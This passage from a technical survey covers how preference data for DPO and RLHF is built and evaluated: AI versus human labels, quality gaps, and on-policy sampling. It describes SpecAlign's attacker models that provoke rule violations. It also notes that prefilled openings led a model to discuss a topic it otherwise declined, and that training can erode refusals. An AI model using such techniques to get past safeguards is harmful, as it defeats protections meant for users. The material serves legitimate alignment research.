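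Yang and colleagues also had a judge relabel the RLCD answers, which shows where the early lead came from. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. At 30 billion, that fell to 55%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the judge's labels 64% of the time. LLaMA-7B could therefore write a bad answer on request even though it could not reliably recognise one. Today's judges are far stronger than either LLaMA model, so labels by construction probably no longer have an advantage for general helpfulness. They should still be useful where judges remain unreliable, as with the checkable constraints in Tülu 3.

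Yang and colleagues did not test DPO, and their result may not apply to it. A reward model can learn to recognize harm from a pair that contains a flagrantly harmful answer. DPO would use the same pair to lower the probability of text that the policy might rarely write unprompted.

### Revisions and deliberate faults

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model draft an answer, criticise it against a written principle, and rewrite it to address the criticism. For the prompt about the blue sky, the critique might be that a ten-year-old cannot read the formula, and the revision might replace it with a comparison to bouncing balls.

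These revisions originally served as examples for SFT. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a later stage that introduced preference data, in which the fine-tuned model judges the harmlessness of responses and its judgements are used to train a reward model. These judgements are also based on principles, sixteen of which Yang and colleagues reproduce. One asks for the less harmful answer but warns against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

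Song lists the critique-and-revise loop as one way to produce preference labels. A developer can mark the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected. CLAIR, a later method, does this with revisions that change the draft as little as possible. The labels are correct only if the revision is better than the draft. If revisions tend to be longer or more cautious, training on these pairs can make the policy's responses longer or more cautious too.

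The opposite approach starts with a good answer and spoils it. A model might be told to insert a wrong number, skip a step in a proof or ignore the requested format. Earlier examples are the GPT-4o answers to a relaxed constraint in Tülu 3 and the weakened copies that worked best for Peng and colleagues. Because the developer knows what is wrong with the rejected response, the label is nearly certain. The risk is that these deliberate errors may not resemble the ones the policy makes by itself.

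Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, search for real failures instead. Their method, SpecAlign, takes its rules from the model specification in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. One round of data generation works as follows:

1. A program samples 8 to 13 rules and puts them in order of priority.
2. A planner model devises a strategy for provoking a violation, and an attacker model turns it into a user request.
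3. A defender model tries to answer within the rules, and a judge decides whether it has broken them.
4. If it has, the answer becomes the rejected response. If not, the attacker tries again, up to five times in all.
5. The model that the developer wants to train answers the same request with the rules in front of it, and this answer becomes the chosen response.

Wang and colleagues used models from the GLM family as the defender because GPT-5.2 broke the rules too rarely to yield many pairs. The GLM models' failures were also closer in wording to the chosen responses. This helps because the two responses in each pair come from different models, and a policy could otherwise learn to tell them apart by style. The published algorithm does not check that the chosen response obeys the rules.

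Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure for ten sets of rules, with between 277 and 720 pairs for each, and trained three models with a mixture of SFT and DPO. The average rule-compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Scores also rose on a test of whether models accept harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the models had not simply learned to refuse more. In a comparison on the Llama model, training with GRPO or RLOO on the same data gave lower compliance.

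### New labels for old pairs

DPO uses only which response won, not the scores. It trains the model to make an answer that a judge scored 8 out of 10 less likely if the other answer scored 9, and to make an answer that scored 2 more likely if the other scored 1. Zhang and colleagues try to recover the information in the scores without generating any new responses.

They add a target score $g$ to the prompt, through an instruction such as "generate responses of score 9". A response now counts as good if its own score $r(x,y)$ is close to the target:

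$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the plain answer about the blue sky has a score of 9 and the technical one a score of 6. With a target of 9, the plain answer gets 0 and the technical one −9, so the plain answer is chosen, as before. With a target of 6, the values are reversed and the technical answer is chosen. Each pair yields two records with opposite labels, which doubles the size of the dataset. Including the target in the prompt lets the policy learn what distinguishes an answer scored 9 from one scored 6. Otherwise the records would contradict each other, and their combined DPO loss would be lowest if the policy did not change its preference between the two answers. After training, users' prompts always carry a target of 10.

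Zhang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard for two of their models.

| Data for DPO | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 21.5 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
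| Reward-augmented UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 30.1 | 59.3 | 43.9 |
| Reward-augmented, half of the prompts | 29.6 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

The gain over plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 9.7 points for Qwen2 and 8.6 for Gemma 2. The dataset in the last row has as many records as plain UltraFeedback, so dataset size cannot explain the whole gain. It may explain much of the gain for Gemma 2, whose lead shrinks to 2.4 points at that size. The instruction to aim for a 10 also helps by itself. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to the Qwen2 model trained with plain DPO, the win rate rose from 21.5 to 24.4. On Arena-Hard, plain DPO had made both models worse, and most of Gemma 2's improvement only recovers that loss.

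Reward augmentation changed average scores on six academic benchmarks only modestly, by between −0.3 and +0.9 points compared with plain DPO across five models. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is somewhat better. After plain DPO, the Qwen2 model assigned much lower probability to rejected responses that had scored 5 or more, and reward augmentation reduced this drop.

The method can work without a judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2 once with plain DPO, used the resulting log-ratios to score the same pairs, and then retrained the original model on the relabelled data. The retrained model scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.3 on Arena-Hard, about the same as with GPT-4's ratings.

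This augmentation addresses a problem specific to direct methods. Zhang and colleagues point out that PPO uses the reward model's scores directly in policy training, so an answer scored 8 still receives nearly as much reward as one scored 9. They did not test whether reward-augmented pairs would improve a reward model.

### What the methods cost

Generation and judging are separate expenses, and the methods divide them differently. The table counts both for one original pair.

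| Method | New text | Judging | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 | Four answers | Sixteen ratings | The judge's biases; near-ties in the wrong order |
| Best and worst of *n* | *n* answers | *n* scores | Extremes that the scorer over- or underrated |
| RLCD | Two answers | None | "Good" answers that failed to follow the instruction |
| Critique and revision | Draft, critique, revision | None, unless someone checks the revision | Changes that are not improvements |
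| Damaged answers | A good answer and a spoiled copy | None, or a checking program | Faults that the policy would not make |
| SpecAlign | A plan, up to five requests with answers, and a compliant answer | One verdict per request | Wrong verdicts; unchecked chosen responses |
| Reward-augmented data | None | None if scores exist | Mistakes in the size of scores as well as their order |

Rating an answer with a large judge takes much more compute than scoring it with a reward model, which reads the answer once and writes nothing. Reward models therefore make it practical to sample 64 responses per prompt. SpecAlign makes many model calls per pair, but Wang and colleagues put the average cost of a pair at under four US cents, or less than $30 for their largest set. Reward augmentation requires less text generation and judging, but makes each training pass about twice as long.

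### AI labels and human labels

All of these methods replace human annotators at some point. *Constitutional AI* could not show how this affects quality, because its reward model was trained on both human and AI preferences. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels directly. They had the language model PaLM 2 L relabel the response pairs in existing human preference datasets, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, by reinforcement learning.

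Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" instead of having it write out a verdict. They repeated this with the responses in reverse order and averaged the results. The reward model could therefore be trained on labels such as 60 to 40, which indicate a close case.

On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model in 71% of comparisons, and the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model in 73%. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred each equally often in direct comparisons. On the harmlessness task, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the SFT model. Combining both kinds of label did not improve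 on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling.

The judge did not have to be larger than the policy either. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators still preferred the trained summariser to the SFT model 68% of the time. But small judges can fail badly on other tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained a preference model on LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels, it agreed with human labels only 35.6% of the time, well below chance. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, agreement rose only to 45.7%.

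These results date from 2023 and cover tasks now considered easy. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. On harder tasks such as complex reasoning and coding, human raters often agree too little for their labels to be a dependable reference, according to Song's survey, also from 2026. This weakens the case for human labels on those tasks, but it doesn't show that AI labels are correct.

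Ivison and colleagues provide broader but less controlled evidence. They trained the same model, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mean of aspects | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
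| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
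| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The three best results all come from synthetic data. Dataset size does not explain their lead, since HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, scored only 57.8 when Ivison and colleagues cut it to the size of UltraFeedback. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the ranking does not show which labels are better. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from GPT-4 and has more varied prompts than many of the other datasets.

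Results vary more among the human datasets than among the synthetic ones. Both Chatbot Arena sets, which consist of votes by visitors to a public website, made the model worse, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues infer that the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. HelpSteer, whose annotators rated several aspects separately, nearly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. The two AlpacaFarm sets provide the closest comparison in the table between human and AI labels. Training on GPT-4's labels gave a score 0.7 points higher but used twice as many pairs, and neither set changed the model's performance much.

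## Does the quality of the better answer or the gap between the two matter more?

A developer can improve a preference pair by making the chosen response better or the rejected response worse. Both changes widen the quality gap, so it is easy to credit one with a gain that came from the other. Two studies used DPO to train the same model, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used pairs in which both responses came from small models, and matched the results of training on Tülu 3's own preference data.

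### Evidence for the chosen response

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them into five tiers, from best to worst. They then varied one response in the preference pair at a time. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
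| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Performance fell by 2.9 points when the rejected response moved up from the worst tier to the high tier, and by 10.7 points when the chosen response moved down from the best tier to the low tier. A wider gap cannot explain the smaller drop, because the reward model's scores for the low and worst tiers were further apart on average than those for the best and high tiers.

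Another experiment used six datasets that separate the two factors more carefully. The scores come from the same reward model, whose scale has no natural zero, so a score of −3 means only that an answer is better than one scoring −5.

| Mean score of chosen responses | Mean gap to rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
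| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. When the gap stayed roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points at a large gap and 7.1 at a small one. Pan and colleagues also cite Khaki and colleagues, who found that using a random sample as the rejected response worked about as well as using the worst one.

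They support the experiments with a theorem. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones a distribution $\pi_r$, and that the two are drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the other terms cancel and the policy learns to match the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_c$, exactly. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become, and that it would be unreasonable to expect much better answers.

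That inference depends on β. Suppose 60% of the chosen explanations of the blue sky and 40% of the rejected ones use an everyday comparison, and the reference model uses one in half of its own. With β = 1, the formula gives a policy that uses comparisons 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, and the policy uses comparisons more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well before it reaches the minimum of the loss, but the policy can still go beyond the chosen responses in whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

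### Evidence for the gap

Geng and colleagues found this kind of overshoot in a small experiment. When asked for bold section headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

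The main experiment used Tülu 3's prompts but replaced all the responses. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. Model size served as the label, so no judge was involved. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks; the starting model's was 57.2.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
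|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's own data | A pool of much larger models | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in Tülu 3's data at 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from Qwen 2.5 3B at 3.98, yet training on the weaker data worked at least as well. GPT-4o's preferences matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9. The new recipe therefore saved the roughly 10,000 US dollars that GPT-4o's annotations for Tülu 3 had cost, without lowering the average score. The Allen Institute for AI later adopted the approach for Olmo 3, its family of open models.

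Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and used the remaining pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DPO raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs lowered it to 56.1, so the gains do not come from imitating the chosen responses.

They explain the effect with a simple classifier, in which a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Learning to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. If one teacher is better, this difference points partly in the correct direction, even when both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which do little harm as long as they are unrelated to the student's.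 For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, they prove that the student improves with at least 90% of such pairs of teachers once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

Assuming random errors is optimistic for language models, because they learn from much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. The difference between two models can also be in the wrong direction. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After DPO on their pairs, the trained model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible for the drop.

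Geng and colleagues then tested how much the gap matters by pairing responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only until it reached the level of the starting model. Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model.

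### How DPO weights an easy pair

The DPO gradient helps explain why a wider gap eventually stops helping. Let $m$ be the scaled margin, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities change as $m$ changes. The chain rule then gives

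$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

The bracket is the direction of the update, and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. The weight falls from $0.5\beta$ when the scaled margin $m$ is 0 to $0.12\beta$ when it is 2 and $0.02\beta$ when it is 4.

Since DPO ignores the judge's scores, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5β, however large the gap in quality between its two responses. The weight then falls at different rates for different pairs. If the rejected response is gibberish, the policy soon learns to separate the two, and the pair contributes little after that. With β = 0.1, a scaled margin of 2 means that the chosen response has gained about 20 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, which is only a small change per token for responses of several hundred tokens.

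The weight applies to both responses in a pair, so as an easy pair's weight approaches zero, the policy also stops learning from the chosen response, however good it is. The policy may therefore learn less from an excellent answer paired with a terrible one than from the same answer paired with a mediocre one.

### Best and worst of many samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how the common practice of pairing a model's best sample with its worst performs as the number of samples grows. They used DPO to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by a reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.8 to 45.2 with the best and worst of 5 samples. It reached 46.9 with 20 samples, then dropped to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

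To find out why, they picked seven responses to each prompt by their position in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the responses closest to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of the mean. Seven positions form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies, using 200 samples per prompt. A follow-up on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples gave these win rates:

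| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Rejecting the response at μ − 2σ worked best, and rejecting the worst one instead scored 7 to 11 points lower. But when the chosen response was the maximum, any rejected response from μ − 2σ up to the mean did almost equally well. Pan and colleagues also found that the rejected response made little difference over a wide range. The last line of the table shows the limit of that range, where even choosing the best of 400 answers helps little because the rejected answer is nearly as good.

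The number of samples matters because the expected gap between the best and worst samples grows with it. For normally distributed scores, the gap is 2.1 standard deviations for 4 samples, 3.5 for 16 and 5.9 for 400. The worst answer is on average half that distance below the mean, or 1.0 standard deviation for 4 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 3.0 for 400. It passes the favourable position of μ − 2σ at just under 30 samples, which fits the peak at 20 and the drop at 60. Real scores are only roughly normal, so the match is approximate.

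It is less certain why an extremely bad answer makes a poor rejected response. Xiao and colleagues argue that the gap in reward becomes so large that the loss saturates. Their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which actually contains the policy's log-ratios, so the argument does not work as written. It can still hold indirectly if the policy quickly learns to separate such pairs. The training loss supports this, since it was lowest on pairs of the highest-reward and lowest-reward answers, although the resulting policies were worse. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 samples is often broken text, such as an answer that repeats itself, which the policy would rarely produce anyway.

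In practice, they recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though for normal scores it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Given the table, this difference should hardly matter. The benefit of many samples is also modest. An earlier study reported 48.2 for the same starting model after DPO on the best and worst of five samples, compared with 49.1 here for 400.

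### When the two responses are nearly alike

A narrow gap can waste a good answer, and it also makes likelihood displacement more likely. In likelihood displacement, the chosen response loses probability during DPO while its margin over the rejected one grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the problem to pairs whose responses are too similar. They show that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so a model trained to refuse unsafe requests may refuse them less often.

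A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has three possible answers to an unsafe request, and one internal number $h$ determines their probabilities. The score of each answer is $h$ multiplied by its position on a scale of compliance: −2 for a curt refusal, −1 for a polite refusal and +1 for doing what the user asks. At $h = 0$ all three are equally likely. A developer now trains the model to prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. The only way to widen that margin is to raise $h$:

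| Answer | Probability at h = 0 | Probability at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 33% | 4% |
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 33% | 11% |
| Compliance | 33% | 84% |

Training has increased the margin and lowered the loss, as intended, but the model now usually complies. The two refusals share most of their meaning, so training on the pair reinforces only the small difference between them, which in this case moves the model towards compliance. Training on a pair that preferred the polite refusal to compliance would have pushed $h$ the other way. Real models have thousands of such internal numbers, so an outcome this extreme is less likely, but still possible.

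Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses to identify pairs likely to cause displacement. In their experiments, filtering out the pairs with high length-normalised scores prevented the loss of refusals. Similarity in wording is separate from similarity in quality. Equally good answers can have hardly a phrase in common, and a correct calculation is far better than a copy with one wrong digit even though the wording is almost identical. Minimal revisions and deliberately damaged answers produce pairs like the two calculations, so their labels are reliable but the risk of displacement is higher.

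Another remedy changes the loss and leaves the data alone. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right).$$

The penalty, whose strength is set by the coefficient λ, stops the policy from reaching a low loss by making both responses less likely. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −5 and −15 gave the same DPO loss, 0.31, as +5 and −5. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the penalty lowers the term inside σ for −5 and −15 from 1 to −1.5, which raises the loss to 1.70. The loss for +5 and −5 stays at 0.31.

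This protection is useful when the policy should give the chosen response. It may suit the weak pairs of Geng and colleagues less well, where the policy is supposed to learn from the difference between the two responses rather than imitate a weaker model's answers.

### Can the two findings be reconciled?

Both studies began from the same checkpoint, so neither the starting model nor its SFT stage can explain the disagreement. These factors may still affect how much any preference data can add. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B responses to 1.5B responses raised the average score of OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a weaker starting model, from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as OLMo 2's own preference data did. Gains were much smaller for the Llama 3 Instruct models, which had already been through preference training, but the preference data used for them also differed.

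The range of response quality explains more. If the quality of chosen responses matters only up to the level of the starting model, a study of mostly poor responses would find a strong effect and a study of good ones would find none. But not all the responses that Pan and colleagues used were below that level. SFT on their best tier alone raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 35.8%, so the responses in that tier must have been much better than what the starting model could write. Using them as the chosen responses still worked better than using the next tier down.

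The conflict comes partly from the benchmarks. The largest effects in Pan and colleagues' work are on AlpacaEval 2. Of their two datasets with large gaps, the one whose chosen responses were better led to scores 8.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but only 3.1 higher on IFEval, 3.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.7 on GSM8K. A gain of 8.7 points on one benchmark raises an average over 11 by only 0.8, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

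A model with a weak average can also be strong on particular benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average as the starting model, but it scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 against 12.2, and 63.1 on MATH against 31.2. When the starting model was trained on pairs of responses from the 3B and 1.5B models, its three largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, MATH and TruthfulQA, and the 3B model had outscored it on all three. Those gains fit the view that the quality of the chosen response matters. Better evidence that a model can learn from the gap comes from benchmarks where the model that wrote the chosen responses scored lower than the starting model. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, but training on pairs with its responses as the chosen ones raised the starting model from 71.3 to 78.6. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 66.2, and pairs with its responses as the chosen ones raised the starting model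 from 76.0 to 79.8.

The source of the rejected responses matters too. Pan and colleagues prove that if the policy itself keeps generating the rejected responses during training, while the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO with a small β is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses. Because probabilities add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the rejected half of the update cancels to a first approximation. The two methods also performed similarly in their experiment, with a win rate of 37.6 for this kind of DPO and 35.8 for SFT. Here the quality of the chosen responses has to matter more than the gap. Geng and colleagues took their rejected responses from a weaker model, so the rejected half did not cancel and the policy could learn what to move away from.

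Together, the results suggest that a pair needs a clear quality gap, that widening the gap further brings little, and that improving the chosen response continues to help on open-ended questions like those in AlpacaEval 2. It is not yet known how large the gap must be in general, because one study measured it in GPT-4o's ratings, another in a reward model's scores and the third in standard deviations. The training also differed, as Geng and colleagues used length-normalised DPO and tuned its settings for each dataset, while Pan and colleagues used plain DPO with fixed settings.

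Two AlpacaEval 2 scores still do not fit the explanation that the quality of the chosen responses drives performance. The model trained on Qwen's weaker responses scored 36.1, while the one trained on Tülu 3's data scored 32.8. Length may partly explain this. Qwen's chosen responses were shorter on average than its rejected ones, which could have kept the trained model's answers short, and the benchmark corrects for length.

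Training on the 72B model's responses did harm, although they were the best available. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fall during that training. They suspect that DPO suppresses good behaviour when both responses are far better than anything the policy writes. The responses may also have been too similar to each other. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, by contrast, the policies learned from their own answers, and even the narrowest gaps left every model at least as good as before.

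## Should the added responses come from the model being trained?

The answer depends on how good the model already is. In DPO experiments from 2024 and 2025, thoroughly trained chat models usually learned more from their own responses, while models with little training beyond SFT learned more from other models' responses. For safety training, however, a model's own responses worked best even if it was lightly trained.

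### What DPO can learn from each source

Sampling rejected responses from the policy finds the faults it actually has, whereas responses from another model often show faults the policy rarely produces. Suppose a policy explains the blue sky with a formula 40% of the time and with a poem 0.1% of the time. If training makes both kinds of answer ten times rarer, users will see 36 fewer formulas in every hundred answers, but less than one fewer poem in every thousand.

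The drawback is that the samples may not include a good answer, in which case the chosen response is only the best of a poor set. If the policy writes an excellent explanation 20% of the time, five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 5%, and even 64 samples raise it only to 47%.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how one step of DPO changes the probability of a response $y$. Apart from a factor for how easily the policy's parameters can change that response, the change in its log-ratio is proportional to

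$$p(y)\,\big(W(y) - W_\pi(y)\big).$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often the response occurs in the data, $W(y)$ is its true chance of beating the responses it is paired with, and $W_\pi(y)$ is the chance implied by the policy's current log-ratios. A response that never occurs in the data has $p(y) = 0$, so it does not change. At the start of training all log-ratios are 0, so $W_\pi(y)$ is one half, and a response becomes more likely only if it wins more than half of its comparisons. A decent explanation of why the sky is blue might win 70% of the time against the policy's other answers but only 20% against GPT-4o's. DPO would make it more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

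The formula assumes that responses are independent. In a real model, the probabilities of similar responses change together, and Kim and colleagues observed that a response close in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. This is why off-policy data can work, although it gives the developer less control over what changes.

They also prove that online DPO converges in a simplified model of alignment, where more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and make the loss easier to minimise. This benefit holds regardless of where the responses come from, so the result supports sampling from the policy only if the policy can produce high-quality responses.

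### Evidence for a model's own responses

The best-known early study is *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), in which Tajwar, Singh and colleagues varied how fresh the training samples were by changing how many the policy generated before each set of updates. With a large batch, the policy has already changed by the time it learns from the last samples.

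In one task, the reward was highest for the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and fresher samples led to faster learning and higher reward. In another, the reward was highest for responses of average length, which the reference model already produced, and freshness made almost no difference. Fresh samples also did better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained to imitate human preferences. These experiments used PPO and other methods that sample during training, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. However, according to the project page, combining on-policy sampling with a loss that makes bad responses less likely, such as DPO's, brings further benefits.

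Lambert and colleagues tested this directly in Tülu 3 by comparing three preference sets built on prompts from the SFT data. The first used only other models' responses. In the second, one response in every pair came from the 8-billion-parameter SFT model that they were about to train, and the third mixed the two kinds of pair. Including the SFT model's responses gave a better average score after DPO than using other models' responses alone. Even the second set was only half on-policy, since the other response in each pair came from a different model, so the experiment supports adding some of the model's own responses but doesn't show that they should replace all others. In the final data, about 19,000 of the 116,000 pairs built on reused SFT prompts included a response from the SFT model.

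### When another model is the better source

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where a model's own responses were clearly the worse choice. They trained a version of Mistral 7B that had been through SFT but no preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five responses from this model and five from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then paired the responses from each source that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Training on Qwen's pairs led to a much higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the model's own pairs.

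The result reversed for two models that had already received more training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.1 with its own responses and 46.9 with Qwen's, and on Arena-Hard the two sources gave nearly equal scores. Gemma-2-9B-it scored higher with its own responses on both benchmarks.

To measure how well a response matches the policy, Wang, Li and colleagues use a consistency weight from earlier work:

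$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

For each token $y_t$ of the response, the numerator is the probability that the policy gives it after the preceding tokens. The denominator sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary to give the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point. The weight is close to 1 if the response resembles text the policy generates and falls towards 0 as the resemblance weakens.

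They also combined the sources in two ways. In one, Gemma rewrote Qwen's responses in its own words. In the other, Qwen supplied the first few tokens of a response and Gemma wrote the rest. For instance, an opening such as "A few years ago" led a model to describe an event that it otherwise declined to discuss.

| Responses used to train Gemma-2-9B-it | Mean reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
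|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
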